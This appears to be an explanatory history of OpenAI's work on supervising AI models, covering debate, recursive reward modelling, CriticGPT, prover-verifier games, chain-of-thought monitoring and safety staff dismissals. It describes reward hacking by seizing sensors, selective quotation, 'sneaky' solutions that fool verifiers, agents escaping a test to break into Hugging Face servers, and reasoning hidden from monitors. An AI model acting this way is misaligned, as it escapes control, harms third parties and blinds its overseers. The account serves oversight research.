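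### Using one model to judge the next

Recursive reward modelling extends RLHF to tasks that people can't judge unaided. Suppose a company wants a model to write programs too long for anyone to check:

1. People use RLHF to train a first model to point out bugs.
2. The first model helps people judge long programs written by a second model.
3. Those assisted judgements become the reward for training the second model.
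4. The second model, now more capable, helps people judge something harder still.

For the method to work, checking a suspected bug must be much easier than finding every bug, as Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023. If it is, people can supervise the bug-finder even when they can't supervise the programmer.

In amplification, the person and the AI helpers produce the answer that the model learns to give. In recursive reward modelling, they only grade the model's answers, so the model can find a solution that none of them would have thought of. But they may also approve a solution they don't understand.

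Christiano also saw a risk that, if people graded a plan by its results, a model could earn a high reward by taking control of the sensors or computers that report those results. He preferred to have people assess a proposed action before anyone carried it out, although this could mean giving up useful knowledge the model had gained about the consequences. He wasn't sure how far Leike disagreed.

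In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI said its main approach to helping people evaluate models was based on recursive reward modelling. It still listed debate and amplification among the techniques it wanted to use. It cited the book summaries and two newer projects, WebGPT and a model that criticised its own answers, as examples of progress. It also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

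### Answers with quotations

The first of the newer projects was *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple web browser. The model gave one command at a time, such as to search, follow a link or save a quotation. When it had finished browsing, it wrote an answer based on the quotations. Barnes and Christiano, who both left OpenAI, suggested the project, and Dario Amodei, who also left, had suggested working on factual errors in language models.

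The model first learned to imitate people using the same browser, from about 6,000 examples. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and the team used most of these to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those written by people using the browser 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with people using the browser more meaningful, partly because the Reddit answers usually came without references and were hard to check.

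WebGPT's quotations made its answers easier to judge, because a labeller could check whether a passage supported a claim without researching the subject. But judging answers this way also rewarded the model for choosing passages that labellers would find convincing, even if most of the evidence pointed the other way. When someone asked in one test whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought could make a wish come true.

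Like Irving with GopherCite, Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. WebGPT, like debate, provided evidence that a judge could check, but it had no opponent rewarded for producing evidence the first model had left out.

### Models that criticise answers

In the next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about short texts and to point out flaws in the answers. When asked to summarise the setting of one story, a model described a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the answer should have mentioned that the story took place in a video game.

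In the main experiment, labellers tried to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

Labellers with help found about 50 per cent more flaws. Many of the extra ones were minor, but they also found more of the serious ones. The deliberate flaws are the best test, because the researchers knew what there was to find. Labellers caught them 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The share of criticisms that were valid was about the same, at 71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without.

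The team then tested whether a model could explain every flaw it could detect. It compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model rated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a criticism of each, and people judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was. The ratings led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink with larger models.

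This suggests that the models could detect problems they didn't put into words, a practical version of the problem ARC illustrated with a diamond in a vault. The models may also have based their ratings on less useful clues, such as a writing style typical of careless labellers. Either way, a person who relies on the written criticisms may miss something that affects the model's rating.

A criticism is like the opening reply in a debate, but here the summary's writer couldn't answer it, so the labeller had to decide alone whether it was fair. Saunders and colleagues admitted that a misleading criticism of a good answer might look just like a fair criticism of a bad one. They hadn't trained a model on the assisted judgements, but they listed that as a next step, along with critics that would help people judge other critics, which would have made the method recursive.

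Their task was also easy for people, who took up to about ten minutes over each summary. Dividing up the checking may not make some harder tasks easier. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it might require answers to complicated economic questions, which might in turn depend on climate predictions.

### How many people worked on alignment

In August 2022, Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities (making models more powerful), about 30 on alignment and about 15 on policy. The 30 alignment researchers didn't include staff who worked on OpenAI's commercial products.

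Oliver Habryka thought about ten full-time-equivalent safety researchers was a more accurate estimate, because he counted WebGPT and InstructGPT mainly as capabilities research. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and considered it one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had done. He thought it would encourage other developers to build models that acted on the web and were harder to supervise.

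Hilton, who had helped lead WebGPT, replied that the project was meant to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness. Christiano also disagreed with Habryka. He thought the risk from WebGPT was small compared with that from training and releasing smarter models.

Both sides were partly right, since a model that can browse the web is useful to customers whatever its developers intended. The figure of 30 includes people who were making OpenAI's existing products follow instructions, so it overstates how many worked on supervising stronger models. But even Habryka's lower figure is more than the seven people on OpenAI's Reflection team at the time of the split.

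### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI brought this research into a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have it do most of the remaining work.

OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike told 80,000 Hours that the total included everything OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. The pledge didn't cover computing power OpenAI bought later. The pledged share was for the problem as a whole, so other teams might use part of it.

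Leike still counted debate and amplification as forms of scalable oversight. After the launch, he wrote that he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had made so many people pessimistic about debate. He had never expected any of these methods to work for arbitrarily powerful systems, and he didn't think obfuscated arguments would be a big obstacle for a while in tasks such as alignment research. He said OpenAI had done little beyond written criticism because language models weren't good enough, though it had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4.

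Christiano agreed that there was little sign yet that obfuscated arguments caused practical problems for systems only modestly better than people. He also said he mainly regretted working on these methods with GPT-3, which he considered premature. OpenAI's reluctance to run debates was therefore partly practical, although Barnes and Irving had blamed the theoretical problem of obfuscated arguments for the end of the original experiments.

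Another OpenAI project from that time was closer to amplification. The researchers had people judge each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, then trained a reward model on those judgements. As in amplification, a person can check the work in small pieces, but the model doesn't hand those pieces to copies of itself. Leike told AXRP that this method was much more effective than rewarding a model only for the right final answer, because the feedback was more detailed. He also said it was very unclear whether the method would stay competitive in the long run.

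### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The Superalignment team also studied what happens when people can't give good feedback even with help. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system:

1. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers.
2. The small model answered new questions, with some mistakes.
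3. They trained a large model on those answers.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

The large model might have learned to copy the small one's mistakes. It might instead have learned what the task was and used its own greater ability to do it. The researchers measured which was closer to the truth with the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

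share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the large one gets 90 per cent when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 per cent when trained on the small model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
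| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, when GPT-4 learned from a model like GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | More, with models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10% | Still far from closing the gap |

For the language questions, the improvement came from also rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the small model's. In chess, the researchers had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This chain resembles amplification's repeated rounds, but no model received help while it was teaching. Chaining models this way made little difference to the language tasks and none to predicting human preferences.

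Those results are relevant to the old disagreement between Irving and Amodei about how well good behaviour generalises. The large models did better than their supervisors in nearly every case, which is encouraging, but the results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task that matters most for RLHF. The large models also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap in size was widest, their accuracy often fell during training as they learned to copy those errors.

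Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder. Language models learn from human writing, so they may imitate a mistaken person more easily than a mistaken small model. Their training text also contains many human-level answers to these tasks but may contain no examples of superhuman performance.

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the supervision, while weak-to-strong generalization depends on the model learning the right thing from poor supervision. If the model doesn't, the method gives the supervisor no argument to examine and no subquestions to check.

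### A second loss of leaders

Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Other researchers on these projects had already left. William Saunders, the first author of the self-critiquing paper, resigned in February, and OpenAI reportedly fired Pavel Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information.

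Leike, who had filled the gap Christiano left, went to Anthropic. Schulman, by then OpenAI's alignment lead, followed him within about three months, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created a later group, the seven-person Mission Alignment team, to promote the company's stated mission. The Next Web describes this team as Superalignment's successor and counts its closure in February 2026 as another step in the same decline, which is misleading if it suggests that the two teams did similar research.

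### CriticGPT

Two of the Superalignment team's projects appeared in the weeks after it closed. The first was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wanted to test AI assistance on realistic work, because most earlier studies of debate had used questions about short stories.

To teach a critic to find bugs, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle ones to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors also checked whether an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked three model-written criticisms of the code alongside their own description, and the team used the rankings for RLHF.

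CriticGPT found many more of the added bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human-written ones 63 per cent of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer lists of problems caught more real bugs, but also contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. The researchers therefore generated 28 possible criticisms of each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

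reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer lists, but nobody knew which value would produce the best training data. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated as flawless. When contractors rechecked the answers where CriticGPT reported a problem, they found a serious flaw 24 per cent of the time. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without CriticGPT, they found one 6 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Flagging those answers is still useful to a company that can't review everything twice.

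CriticGPT attacks an answer as a debater would, but the model that wrote the code can't reply, and the critic is rewarded for critiques that a contractor likes rather than for beating an opponent. McAleese and colleagues recognised that a single round of criticism might be much weaker than a debate. They also called it only the first step of recursive reward modelling. Saunders and colleagues had proposed the next step two years earlier.

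OpenAI didn't test whether training ChatGPT with CriticGPT's help would make ChatGPT better, because doing so would have been too expensive. Better bug-finding probably improves the training data, but if the critic makes the same mistake every time, the next model could learn it. DeepMind's 2026 experiment, in which Bob criticised Alice's solutions during training, came closer to testing this.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

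In its other late project, the team tried to make models' solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model to solve primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than they had with solutions the model wrote before this training.

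The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, played two roles. In its "helpful" role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in its "sneaky" role it tried to write incorrect ones that the verifier would accept. The most successful reward was:

| Solution | Reward |
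|---|---|
| More convincing than average, and of the kind its role requires | +c |
| More convincing than average, but of the wrong kind | −c |
| No more convincing than average | −1 |

Here c is how far the verifier's score for the solution is above the batch average. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest convincing mistakes, then retrained the prover from its starting point.

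Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate while staying readable. People checked them about as accurately as they had checked the untrained model's solutions. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The verifier also had to be the right size. One that used a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one that used as much as the prover didn't become more robust, and its prover's solutions were hard for people to follow.

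Sneaky solutions that fooled the small verifier also became harder for people to spot, although the pilot study that found this had design flaws. If the finding holds, a small model could stand in for people during much of the training.

The two roles resemble an honest and a dishonest debater, but they never answer each other. The verifier sees one solution at a time, as a judge does in consultancy, and has to find any flaw without help. In complexity theory, this is closest to checking a proposed solution to a sudoku, and it lacks the exchanges that let a judge in a debate decide harder problems.

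The game also requires correct answers, which the researchers need to reward the two roles differently and to train the verifier. They used problems with known answers and left for later the problems without them, which scalable oversight is meant to handle.

### Reading a model's reasoning

From 2024, OpenAI trained models to write out their reasoning before they answered, which gave researchers another way to supervise them. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads that reasoning and looks for signs of cheating, deception or a harmful plan. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that this might be one of the few effective ways to supervise superhuman models.

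The method has already been useful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what investigators know about the incident comes from the reasoning the agents wrote down.

Monitoring doesn't require an opposing model or dividing the problem into parts, but it provides a different kind of assurance from debate. A monitor can notice that a model intends to sabotage a program, but it will find no such intention when the model makes an honest mistake. The model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced it, and careless training could teach the model to hide its motives.

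OpenAI's evidence suggests that monitoring is becoming less reliable. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document about the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and found that Astra had much more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. In an outside test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

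Part of the reason may be a change in how Astra works. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. Astra can send information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more computation before writing the next token. A model with 100 layers that uses each of them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, and it costs less to run. It may also need to write down less of its reasoning.

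Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied in September that the longest chain of computation behind each of Astra's tokens was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a fair answer to the claim that Astra does most of its thinking out of sight, but it doesn't address the worry that later models will use the technique much more. The decline that OpenAI measured in Astra is also a problem, whatever caused it.

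### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been pressing for companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on the subject, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Each reported a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

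Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given Wang access to for recruiting. Wang said that the IT department hadn't acted on a request to remove the access, and that Wang had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak believed he was really fired for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said the three had been fired "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter, they said they feared former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to let outside safety auditors work inside the company and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also denied being the source of a news report about OpenAI's less readable models, according to Engadget's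 *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that the industry needed a shared commitment to preserve monitoring. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

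The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, so nobody outside can judge how serious it was. Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, so his account is hard to check too. The two sides do agree, among other things, that the industry should preserve monitoring. With the dismissals, OpenAI lost three people who had worked on preserving it. Their letter went to several bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined the month before.

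### How soon oversight research returned

WebGPT appeared less than 11 months after Christiano left in late January 2021, and the self-critiquing paper less than 17 months after. The self-critiquing paper better marks the end of the publication gap, because Saunders and colleagues set out to measure whether a model could help people judge, which was the purpose of amplification and debate. WebGPT was mainly an attempt to answer questions well, and its quotations happened to make the judge's work easier.

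Oversight research returned faster than interpretability research, which took about 28 months to resume. Leike soon arrived to lead the oversight work, while Olah's former colleagues had no leader. OpenAI also kept experienced researchers, including Jeffrey Wu, Long Ouyang and Saunders, who co-wrote the self-critiquing paper.

The gap in OpenAI's debate research began when Irving left in 2019, and one element of debate, criticism, returned two and a half to three years later. OpenAI's experiments up to July 2024 didn't include a model defending its answer against an opponent or use trained critics to supervise better critics. OpenAI had rebuilt a research programme on helping people judge AI systems, but it had yet to show that the help could keep pace as the systems improved.

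OpenAI has since funded some of the more theoretical work elsewhere. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Irving's former employer, the UK AI Security Institute. The grant makes up about a fifth of the fund, which totals more than £27 million and supports subjects such as game theory and complexity theory, the field used in the original proofs about debate. OpenAI said that such research would matter if today's main methods failed to scale, and that outside researchers were often as well placed to do it. OpenAI has no say in which projects the fund chooses.
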